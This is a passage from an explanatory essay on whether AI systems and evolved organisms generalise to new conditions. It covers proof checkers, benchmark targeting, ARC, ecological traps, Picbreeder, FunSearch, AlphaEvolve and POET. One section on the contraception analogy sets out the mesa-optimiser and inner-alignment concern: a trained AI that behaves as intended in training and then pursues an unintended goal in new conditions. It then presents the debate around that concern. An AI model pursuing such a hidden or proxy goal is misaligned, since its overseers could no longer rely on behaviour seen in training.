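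Outsiders could instead invent a small mathematical system with unfamiliar axioms and ask a model to prove theorems in it. A model that had learned general rules of inference should do about as well as it does on familiar theorems of similar difficulty, while one that relied on remembered arguments should do much worse. Matching the difficulty would be hard, though, and the new system might still resemble an existing one closely enough for old arguments to carry over.

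### What reasoning, search and proof checking add

A language model that answers immediately has to get from the question to the answer without intermediate results. In a long chain of thought, each step may resemble something in the training data even if the whole argument does not.

Errors accumulate in long reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a 100-step argument will be entirely right 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-step argument only 0.7 per cent of the time.

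Search compensates for errors by making more attempts. With 500 independent attempts at the 500-step argument, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one is entirely right. Some systems search in other ways, such as repeatedly altering a program and keeping the better versions. But search is useful only if something can pick out the successes. If a checker can test each step as the model writes it, the model needs to redo only the faulty steps, about five in this example, instead of making hundreds of complete attempts.

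In mathematics, Lean can check proofs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether a proof looks convincing. Experts still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of its model's proofs, but did not make clear in its announcement whether Lean guided the search for proofs or only checked finished ones.

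Ord pointed out that a system that generates something new must also judge whether it is any good, which is hardest when the new thing is unlike all the known examples. A learned sense of what a good proof looks like might fail there, but a proof checker does not, because the same rules of logic apply to unfamiliar arguments. People programmed those rules, so when a system combines a model with a checker, some of its ability to generalise comes from outside the network.

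shash42 argues that thinking is itself a form of optimisation if a model can verify its own work, and that longer thought can lead to simpler and more general principles. But verification cannot supply a missing idea. If a model has almost no chance of proposing the step that a proof needs, a few more attempts will not help, which may be why the released Claude models failed without the student's notes. Many subjects also have nothing like a proof checker. A weather model can produce thousands of possible forecasts, but nobody can check them until the weather arrives.

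### Mistakes on easy questions

Freeborn notes that the best models can outperform people at some difficult tasks but fail badly at others that people find easier.

A single test score may not show why such failures happen. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly. It might have learned the rules needed for all of them but have a 3 per cent chance of a random slip on each try. It would then answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time. Or it might lack the rule needed for 3 per cent of the questions, get those wrong every time, and never fail on the rest. Repeating the questions would distinguish these cases. Close variants of each question would test whether the model has learned a rule, since it should apply a learned rule equally well when the details change.

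Longer reasoning may do little to fix some mistakes, such as misreading an image, because the model reasons from what it has already extracted from the image. If that leaves out how two lines cross, for instance, the model may reason correctly from a wrong description.

Freeborn describes two opposite reactions to this unevenness. Some people ask how a system could succeed at such hard tasks without real understanding, and others ask how it could fail at such easy ones if it had any. Freeborn answers with the *fractured understanding hypothesis*, which holds that networks often learn real regularities, but as separate fragments that each work in a limited area, and seldom as a few principles that apply everywhere. Freeborn developed this idea mainly with networks in well-defined settings such as geometry and algebra, and leaves language models for later work. If it also holds for language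 models, their skill at proving theorems would be weak evidence of their skill at reading a diagram.

### When a test stops being new

Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC to measure how well a system learns tasks it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle and some puzzles are secret, so remembering old answers is not enough.

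Training on similar puzzles can still make such puzzles less new to a model. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on a set of ARC puzzles hidden from the public, far above earlier language models. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist for practice, so this was allowed, and o3 still had to find rules it had not been given. But the score does not measure how well o3 would have done without practice on that kind of puzzle. ARC Prize has since introduced ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

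AI companies can add training data for almost any task they can describe. If a model does badly on one kind of spreadsheet problem, the company can pay people to write thousands of similar problems, or have another model generate them, and train on the solutions. This is direct fit in practice, and it is a real improvement for users who need help with spreadsheets.

The practice makes test scores harder to interpret. Testers used to worry mainly that exact questions and answers had leaked into the training data. shash42 argues that keeping them out is no longer enough, because a company can now optimise for a test if it knows what kind of question the test contains. Researchers call this "benchmaxxing". Suppose a model's score on a new test rises from 40 to 90 per cent in six months. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the company found a way to make its models reason better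 in general or bought a large collection of similar questions.

Access to the training data would help answer this question. Udandarao and colleagues could search the datasets used to train image models, which let them show that the models' success on a concept depended on how often it appeared in training. Outsiders can't do this for the leading models of 2026, because the developers keep the training sets private. Even with full access, some judgements would be difficult, such as whether a million generated problems that follow the same method as a test question count as examples of it.

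shash42 thinks that companies can now optimise for any fixed test with relative ease, and that a useful test would have to keep changing in unpredictable ways. Everyday use already does this to some extent. As soon as models become good at one kind of task, people try them on others, which exposes new gaps. The number of tasks that people can describe grows so quickly as their requirements combine that companies could not collect data for all of them. In shash42's view, models often cope with unfamiliar requests, particularly when these combine things they have already seen, and the next thing to measure is how quickly they learn from new experience.

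Unsolved problems are harder to target with training data than most tests, because no company can buy examples of a proof that nobody has found. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore better evidence of genuine generalisation than a high benchmark score. But companies can still train heavily on solved problems in the same field, so a proof in number theory is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a field with little data and no way to check its answers.

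## Does natural selection prepare organisms for new conditions?

Some people expect further training to close the remaining gaps in AI systems, even if nobody understands how. An analogy with evolution makes this seem plausible. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it has produced organisms that live almost everywhere on Earth, including people, who can prove theorems and travel to the Moon. Training a neural network also improves a score step by step without foresight, so enough of it might have similar results.

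The analogy supports this hope only if selection prepares organisms for conditions their ancestors never met, and if training resembles selection in whatever way makes that possible. Showing that organisms thrive in familiar conditions is not enough, since networks already perform well on inputs similar to their training examples.

### Parallels between evolution and learning

Hasson and colleagues list five parallels between evolution and learning, which they apply to brains and artificial networks alike:

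| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| Organisms produce many offspring, which vary | The learner samples its surroundings densely and widely |
| Genes preserve adaptations, and mutations adjust them | Connections preserve knowledge, and experience adjusts them |
| Combinations of genes can produce very different organisms | Combinations of connections can represent very complex patterns |
| The environment weeds out badly adapted variants | An objective strengthens connections that lead to useful behaviour |
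| The process repeats over generations | The process repeats over experiences |

The parallel between offspring and samples is loose, because offspring are rival solutions to a problem, while samples are the data a solution has to fit. *Generalization as the Great Leap in Evolvability* (Frank, 2026) offers a closer match. The connections between genes correspond to a neural network's parameters, the environments in which a species has lived to the network's training data, and new environments to its test data.

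Hasson and colleagues compare neural networks to natural selection to argue that a blind process can produce complex abilities. They don't argue that those abilities will survive a drastic change. They write that selection fits organisms to a particular niche, such as the deep sea or the desert, and does not find designs that could survive everywhere. An organism moved outside that niche may die, just as networks fail when they have to extrapolate.

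### When old cues mislead

Animals cannot measure in advance how many offspring a choice will bring, so they rely on cues such as smells, colours and patterns of light. When people suddenly change an environment, a cue that used to indicate a good choice may stop doing so while animals continue to follow it. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an *evolutionary trap*, or an *ecological trap* if the choice is about where to live.

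Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Asphalt and some buildings also reflect polarised light. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, they reflect it more strongly than streams do, and insects lay eggs on them and the eggs die. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, add that artificial light makes the trap worse. Insects evolved to navigate by moonlight, and a lamp shining on asphalt at night makes a road look like a pond to them.

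While water was the main source of strongly polarised reflections, "lay eggs in water" and "lay eggs where the light is most polarised" led to the same behaviour. Selection could not favour one over the other, just as CoinRun's training reward was the same whether an agent learned to reach the coin or to run to the right. The insects' rule also extends beyond the natural range. When a surface polarises light more strongly than a real stream does, they are more attracted to it than to the stream.

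Other traps do less obvious damage. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* reports that red-backed shrikes, which are songbirds, prefer open farmland in northwest Europe even though they breed less successfully there than in nearby forests. The adults survive, so a count of birds on farmland could make it look like good habitat. National Geographic (2013) describes a Cuban tree frog trying to swallow a Christmas light. The species presumably evolved to attack small glowing things when those things were insects.

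Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trap can lead to extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it adapts. But examples of traps do not show how often selection leaves animals unprepared, because biologists have more reason to write about a species that fails near roads than about one that copes. Living species are also a biased sample, because their ancestors survived every earlier change. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that more than 99 per cent of all species that ever existed are extinct, so the robustness of today's organisms partly reflects the loss of the others.

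### Rescue by further selection

A population can sometimes survive a change that kills most of its members. When it recovers by adapting genetically, biologists call the recovery *evolutionary rescue*. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives the example of a chemical that kills all but the few individuals with a mutation that lets them break it down, so only those few reproduce.

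Suppose one animal in 10,000 has the mutation. In a population of 100,000, about ten animals survive, and if their numbers double each generation, the population recovers in about 13 generations. A population of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no resistant animal, in which case it dies out.

The mutation appeared by chance, not because the chemical was coming, and may have been useless or slightly harmful until the chemical arrived. The population changed because selection acted again under the new conditions, which is equivalent to retraining a face recogniser after it has failed on profiles. In both cases the improvement comes after the failures, too late for the animals without the mutation.

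A population has an advantage over a single trained network because its members differ, so a few may survive a change that most do not. But selection is often too slow to keep up with rapid changes caused by people, as *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes.

The stability of a trap also depends on how animals acquire their preferences. *Trapped by habitat choice* describes traps as very stable when genes directly fix the choice of habitat, and less stable when animals come to prefer the kind of habitat they grew up in. In the second case, a few strays end up in the better habitat by accident, their offspring prefer it, and their greater breeding success spreads the preference.

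### How past variety can speed up adaptation

Natural selection could prepare organisms for some new conditions, even though it cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) point out in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that learning does not need foresight. A learner uses past experience to guide its behaviour in new situations, which works if they resemble the old ones. Selection could work similarly by changing how organisms develop, so that mutations, though still random, more often produce the kinds of change that were useful before.

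*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) tested this with simulated logic circuits. Each circuit received four true-or-false inputs, and selection favoured circuits whose output matched a goal. One goal was to output "true" if the first two inputs differed from each other or the last two did. Some populations always had the same goal. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations. A circuit might then have to detect whether the first two inputs matched instead of whether they differed. The changing goals all combined the same smaller tasks.

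After a few thousand generations of changing goals, circuits could often adapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Circuits evolved for a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when the goal changed. The more adaptable circuits had separate parts for the smaller tasks, and one mutation at certain positions in their genomes could switch a whole part from one task to another.

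These circuits also had an advantage on some new goals. Parter and colleagues made the two kinds of population compete directly. The descendants of circuits evolved under changing goals took over in about 75 per cent of runs when the new goal combined familiar tasks in a new way, and in about 70 per cent when one of the tasks was entirely new. When the goal was chosen at random, each kind was equally likely to win. A second simulation, in which RNA molecules evolved to fold into target shapes, showed a similar advantage for new combinations but no significant advantage for shapes with a new part.

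In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked what else helps. They simulated a network of genes that influence one another's activity as an embryo develops into an adult. The adults resembled insects with four features, such as antennae and front wings, that could each be present or absent. Eight combinations formed a family, and the researchers selected for three of them in turn. They then started the evolved networks from random embryos and recorded which adults developed.

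| Conditions during evolution | Adults that the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changed every 2 generations | A single compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| Target changed every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changed every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three other members of the family |
| Moderate rate of change, with noise in the targets or a cost on strong connections | The targets, with other members of the family somewhat more common |
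| Moderate rate of change, with a cost that favoured having fewer connections | All eight members of the family |

Without noise or a penalty on connections, the networks overfitted. Their match to the whole family improved at first and then worsened, while their match to the three past targets kept improving. With only three examples, some features will occur together by coincidence, and a network with plenty of connections can build the coincidence into development. A penalty on connections discourages this but preserves the connections within each feature, which were useful for every target. A fairly wide range of penalties worked, but penalties above that range stopped the network from capturing even the past targets.

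A penalty on circuit size can also reduce adaptability. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant for adaptable circuits, even slight selection for smaller circuits destroyed most of their adaptability within a few tens of generations. Separate parts for separate tasks require extra gates, which bring no benefit if the goal never changes. Such a penalty therefore seems to favour generality only while the environment keeps changing in ways that make a general design useful.

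In both studies, the new goals that organisms handled well shared their structure with the old ones, much as image models recombine familiar objects. Such recombination helped little with the random goals. The studies also measured how readily suitable variants appeared, not whether existing organisms could already cope. When the goal changes, the current generation may still fail, but a suitable variant appears after fewer generations, so the main effect of varied past environments was comparable to faster retraining in a network.

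Frank also expects double descent, the improvement seen in very large neural networks, to occur in large networks of genes. Frank therefore predicts that yeast will generalise more than bacteria, and animals and plants more than yeast, but offers no new data. The double-descent experiments behind the prediction mostly tested networks on new examples from their training distribution, so they give little reason to expect that a more complex organism will cope with an entirely new kind of environment.

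### What fits in a genome

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) proposes another way evolution might favour general solutions. The genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain, so it can contain only rules for building them. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

A rough calculation shows that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 100 billion. A complete list would therefore take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold. The genome of the roundworm *C.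 elegans* could hold such a list, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would take fewer than 60,000 bits to specify.

Zador suggests that the genomic bottleneck selects for wiring rules that work in many parts of the brain and for many tasks. For example, the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have quite similar wiring. The limit may itself be useful, since a larger human genome was biologically possible. Some lungfish have genomes more than 40 times the size of ours.

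The calculation proves that the genome compresses its instructions, but not that the compressed rules suit new conditions. An insect's attraction to polarised light, for example, is a short, general rule that can fail in new conditions. Ordinary network training doesn't force similar compression, because it adjusts every connection directly. If compression made evolved brains general, training might lack something crucial to generalisation unless engineers add a similar constraint.

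### Evolving the ability to learn

Selection can also prepare organisms for change by making them able to learn. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that runs over generations and learning as an inner loop that runs within each lifetime. Evolution does not have to fit organisms to a particular environment in advance if they can adjust to it by learning.

Animals that have to learn a skill are at a disadvantage until they have learned it. Zador compares a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult ability from birth with one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults of both species are equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, as it can when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might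 be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

Many animals rely heavily on inborn behaviour. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that selection restricts learning to what an animal needs for survival. Evolution therefore does not necessarily produce general learners.

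Learning also needs feedback. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how animals often respond to new situations in old ways, so they have to survive the first mistake to learn from it. Some traps offer only one chance in a lifetime. For example, an insect that lays all its eggs on a road instead of in a pond, and dies soon afterwards, cannot learn from the mistake.

### Rules that selection cannot find

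The computer scientist Leslie Valiant derived a mathematical limit on evolution in *Evolvability* (2009). Valiant treats an organism as a function from conditions to responses, and compares it with an ideal function that always gives the best response. Each generation has a limited number of variants, each variant meets a limited number of conditions, and selection favours the variants that respond best. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if this process can get close to any of them without the number of generations growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

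Some rules that are easy to state are not evolvable. Suppose an organism receives 100 signals, each on or off at random, and should flee whenever an odd number of the signals in a certain group are on. An organism that monitors the wrong group will be right only half the time on average, even if its group differs from the right one by a single signal. Selection therefore cannot favour a nearly correct rule over other wrong ones, and there are about 10³⁰ possible groups to try. Valiant showed that no process of this kind can evolve such rules efficiently.

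A learner that works differently can find the rule quite easily by solving equations. Each situation and its correct response give an equation about which signals are in the group, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough. So evolution might produce a learner that can discover rules that selection could never have built in directly.

Valiant's theory also measures performance over the conditions that organisms meet. Even when a function is evolvable, the theory does not guarantee good responses in other conditions.

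### Human intelligence as evidence

People are the best evidence that natural selection, which has no foresight, can lead to genuine generalisation. The engineers who planned the first Moon landing had no earlier landings to interpolate from. They used physical laws that people had learned almost entirely from observations made on Earth, and those laws held in a place nobody had visited.

Zador thinks the last step towards human intelligence may have been fairly easy. Vertebrates emerged about 500 million years ago, and the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place by about 100 million years ago. Modern humans appeared only within the last few hundred thousand years, and there is no evidence that their brains use principles that mouse brains don't. On this view, most of the difficulty lay in building an animal that could see, move and find food.

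But our only example of such intelligence is our own species. Anyone who asks how likely it is to evolve belongs to a species in which it did, so we would observe one success whether it evolves on most planets with life or on one in a billion. Our existence shows that selection can produce this kind of intelligence, but is little evidence of how often it does. Other mammals had a neocortex for about as long as our ancestors did, and as far as anyone knows, none of them developed mathematics.

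The example also gives little guidance on how much optimisation would be enough. Zador points out that evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Training differs from evolution in so many ways that it could need far less computation or far more.

Much of what people can do also comes from what earlier people learned. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) roughly estimates how much faster this process is than genetic evolution. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, nearly all that learning is lost when the animal dies. If culture passes on just one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it does through genes. The estimate treats one adjustment in a brain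 as comparable to one generation of selection, which is very uncertain, but the difference in speed is clearly large.

Culture helps explain how people came to live in deserts and in the Arctic without first evolving into separate species. They learned to make suitable clothes and shelters, and taught their children these skills. Selection had prepared them by giving them the ability to gather and share new information, but it had not given them the skills themselves. A network that can't learn after training lacks this ability, however well it fits its training data.

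### The argument from contraception

Some AI safety researchers draw a more worrying lesson from evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers the possibility that a trained network is itself an optimiser, searching for ways to achieve some objective. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and the training algorithm the *base optimiser*. The network's objective might differ from the one used in training, and the paper uses the term *inner alignment* for the problem of making the two match.

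People who worry about AI systems pursuing unintended goals often compare natural selection to the base optimiser and humans to the mesa-optimiser. Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it did not give people a desire to spread their genes as widely as possible. It gave them other desires, including a desire for sex, which usually led to children in the conditions of the time. Many people now knowingly use contraception, which separates sex from having children, and learning how evolution works does not make them stop. Overeating sugar is a similar example, which *Evolution of the polycrisis* classes as an evolutionary trap for people in places where sugar is plentiful. By analogy, a powerful AI system might behave as intended in training and then, in new conditions, pursue something that had merely accompanied the intended goal.

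Pope thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training misrepresents both. It treats our ancestors' environment as training and the modern world as deployment, as if a fixed system had moved from one to the other. But people alive today have learned from modern experiences since birth, so Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as the products of different training runs. It is unsurprising that similar learners develop different behaviour from different data, and this does not show how a trained network will behave when only its inputs change.

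Pope also argues that evolution had far less control over people's goals than developers have over a network's. Selection could influence behaviour only through genes, once per generation, while each brain made over a billion adjustments in response to its own reward signals. To recreate this, developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process that shaped it, and let it run without supervision, which Pope considers an obviously bad way to build AI.

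*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in rejecting all use of evolution as evidence about AI. Knowing why something happened in one case does not make that case irrelevant to others, and Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past examples. The objection is reasonable, but anyone who uses the contraception example must still identify a feature of AI training that could produce the same result. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are more direct evidence, because they came from the kind of training at issue and learned nothing further after the coin moved.

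Others dispute whether humans are a case of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure, because there are now so many humans. It adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier ones. But we would also find no ruins if such species hardly ever evolved, so the lack of ruins is weak evidence about what usually happens to them. In the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, one participant notes that people have far more children than they would by chance but far fewer than they could. Whether humans count as aligned therefore depends on whether we compare them with chance or with the maximum possible.

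Pope's reply also weakens the hopeful version of the analogy. If evolution differs too much from AI training to show that networks will acquire the wrong goals, its success in producing human intelligence is weak evidence that training will produce the same generality. The comparison with insects is less vulnerable to this objection. An insect with an inborn attraction to polarised light responds to roads with a behaviour fixed by past selection, much as a network with fixed weights applies what it learned in training to new inputs.

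## Does artificial evolution close gaps that other training leaves?

If gradient training differs too much from natural selection to share its strengths, engineers can copy selection more closely. They have done so for about fifty years. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, such as networks with different weights, and repeats three steps:

1. It makes new candidates by changing existing ones at random or combining parts of several.
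2. It gives each candidate a score for how well it does the task.
3. It keeps the best candidates as parents for the next generation and discards most of the others.

The earlier network, which predicts wx, has one training example, an input of 1 with a label of 2. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm starts with three candidate networks, whose weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The last has the smallest error, so the algorithm keeps it and makes randomly altered copies, perhaps with weights of 1.3 and 1.8. It then keeps the copy with 1.8, which has the smallest error so far. Gradient descent would calculate which way to move w instead of trying random changes.

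For a network with a million weights, gradient descent calculates a million slopes at each step, whereas an evolutionary algorithm gets only one score per candidate. But evolution can use scores that have no slope, such as whether a program passes a test or whether a person likes a picture.

Like the training loss, a fitness score computed on a fixed training set can't distinguish candidates that differ only on cases outside the set, however many generations pass. Artificial evolution can therefore do better than other training on those cases only if it tends to produce different candidates, if its score includes other information, or if it tests candidates in more varied environments.

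### Breeding pictures

From 2008 until about 2016, visitors to a website called Picbreeder could breed pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the site generated new pictures from them. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The networks started very simple, and mutations sometimes added a unit or a connection.

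Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took the evolved network behind one of these pictures, a skull. They used gradient descent to train another network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. To compare the networks, the researchers plotted each unit's activity at every pixel as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and different units handled the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry before its final layer, and its units formed a patchwork of fine detail that looked little like a skull.

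Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth and changing another made the skull wink, and the picture generally remained a skull. In the trained network, such changes produced meaningless distortions. The researchers chose the examples that showed each network at its best, but also published the rest.

The trained network's structure is called a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. If large models have this fault, it should do most harm where training data are sparse, since a rule learned in one context would not carry over to another. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens,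 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but it may do so with a single method of adding or with several separate methods that all work.

Both networks in the skull experiment reproduce a picture that covers every pixel position used in training, so the experiment does not measure prediction in a gap. The evolved network's advantage is that small changes to it produce other sensible pictures, which might help it learn something new. People chose its ancestors, and Kumar and colleagues note that people find symmetry attractive. The evolved network therefore benefited from human judgement as well as from mutation and selection.

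### The same algorithm with a target

In an earlier experiment, described in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again with Picbreeder's own algorithm, but replaced human judgement with a score for how closely each candidate resembled the target picture. They made 20 attempts at each picture, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

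| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts with a target | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | None | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | None | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | None | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley blame the target. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept them because they were interesting, but a score for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them. Such a score rewards candidates that match the target piece by piece, and each piece adds connections, which also explains why even the successful networks were so untidy.

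The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attempts with a target, because nobody had asked Picbreeder's users for a skull, and the researchers chose it afterwards from thousands of published pictures. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm had found the skull only once, but reply that Picbreeder reliably produced interesting pictures of some kind. That is true, but of limited use to someone who needs to solve a particular problem. Still, the experiment shows that mutation and selection do not automatically produce well-organised networks.

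### Can gradient descent find the same structure?

Later experiments suggest that a network's layout matters as well as its training method. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the distinctive wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and trained it with gradient descent. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical units. They also developed a method that repeatedly removes units from a dense network if they behave almost like others in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left a much clearer structure.

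The researchers measured the structure by changing each weight slightly and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero, even when they left the same number of weights. The new method scored above zero, but only near a certain number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, so an engineer would have to find the right number for each task.

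Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the layout fixed and changed the training objective. They added a second network, trained to compress the first network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Including the reconstruction error in the first network's loss favours regular patterns. When trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the first network developed more symmetrical units than it did with ordinary gradient descent. This did not happen from every random starting point, and the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate. Two of the team, Lehman and Stanley, had also worked on the skull comparison.

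Sheppard and colleagues then tried the method on division modulo 97, which is related to the clock arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues studied. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. With weight decay alone, the typical run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the unseen problems. The best version of the new method needed 8,000, though these figures leave out the training of the second network. The unseen problems used the same numbers as the training problems, so the experiment shows that the network learned a rule faster but doesn't show that it can handle a new kind of case.

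Gradient descent can therefore produce some of the structure that seemed unique to Picbreeder. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) reports that picture networks evolved with an automatic score combined features more often when the score rewarded compositional structure than when it rewarded something else, although the networks were about the same size.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models that can interpret images, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, people had reached a car through a face, an eye and a frog, while the AI reached one through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Over 2,000 sessions, people produced more visual variety than any version of the AI system. Giving the AI users 100 or 1,000 different personalities brought them close to people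 on some measures, so diversity among users seems to matter. The paper did not examine whether the resulting networks were as well organised as the human-bred ones.

### Programs that a computer can score

A score can also supply evidence missing from the training data. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, evolves computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones, and an evaluator runs them and scores the results.

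FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets* in an eight-dimensional grid. Each dimension has three possible values, so the grid has 3⁸, or 6,561, points. Lines wrap around at the edges, so any two points determine exactly one third point on their line. A cap set contains no complete line, and the aim is to make it as large as possible. FunSearch evolved a short program that gives each point a priority. Another program adds the points in that order, leaving out any that would complete a line. One evolved program produced a set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. It is easy to check that the set contains no complete line, because 512 points form only 130,816 pairs.

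AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in 2025, extends the idea to longer programs and many more kinds of problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the measure of fitness. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, high-scoring programs return to the collection the model works from. The system also preserves variety, for instance by evolving several populations or keeping the best program of each length, so one early success is less likely to crowd out everything else, as the resemblance score did in the skull experiment.

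AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. In tests on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Other teams have since built similar systems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source version equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

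These systems can go beyond known answers because every evaluation produces new information. When FunSearch ran the program that built the 512-point set, the evaluator measured the size of a set that was in no one's data. Training a network for longer on a list of known cap sets would not have provided that measurement. The language model also contributed a great deal, since random changes to a program's text usually break the program.

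Models can sometimes benefit from such checks without evolutionary search. Two released Claude models reached the faster 3SUM algorithm within two prompts when they started from a student's notes.

How well the results generalise depends on the problem. For a cap set, the evaluator checks everything that matters, so there are no untested cases in which the answer could fail. The rule for assigning jobs, however, was scored in a simulation based on past workloads, and it could do badly if future workloads change. The search collects new evidence about candidates, but only under conditions that the evaluator can simulate.

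Writing the evaluator also takes expertise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of what the system appears to find by itself therefore comes from the people who repeatedly corrected its instructions.

### Generating the tasks as well

Artificial evolution can also change the tasks during training. Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new things without a final goal. Open-ended training keeps producing new tasks and agents together.

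Wang, Lehman and colleagues built an early example, POET, in 2019. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The program mutates the courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers. Each walker practises on its own course, but the program regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. In one case, a walker had learned to cross flat ground with one knee dragging. A copy of it on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when the program moved that copy back to flat ground, it outperformed the original.

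POET produced agents that could complete difficult courses on which the same training method failed when applied directly. As with the skull, the useful intermediate steps did not always look like progress towards the final task. But each agent specialised in one course, so POET was better at solving hard tasks than at producing one agent that could handle any new task.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a Google DeepMind team used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated 3D world, adjusting the mix of tasks as the agents improved. The final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. It then earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could do, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training.

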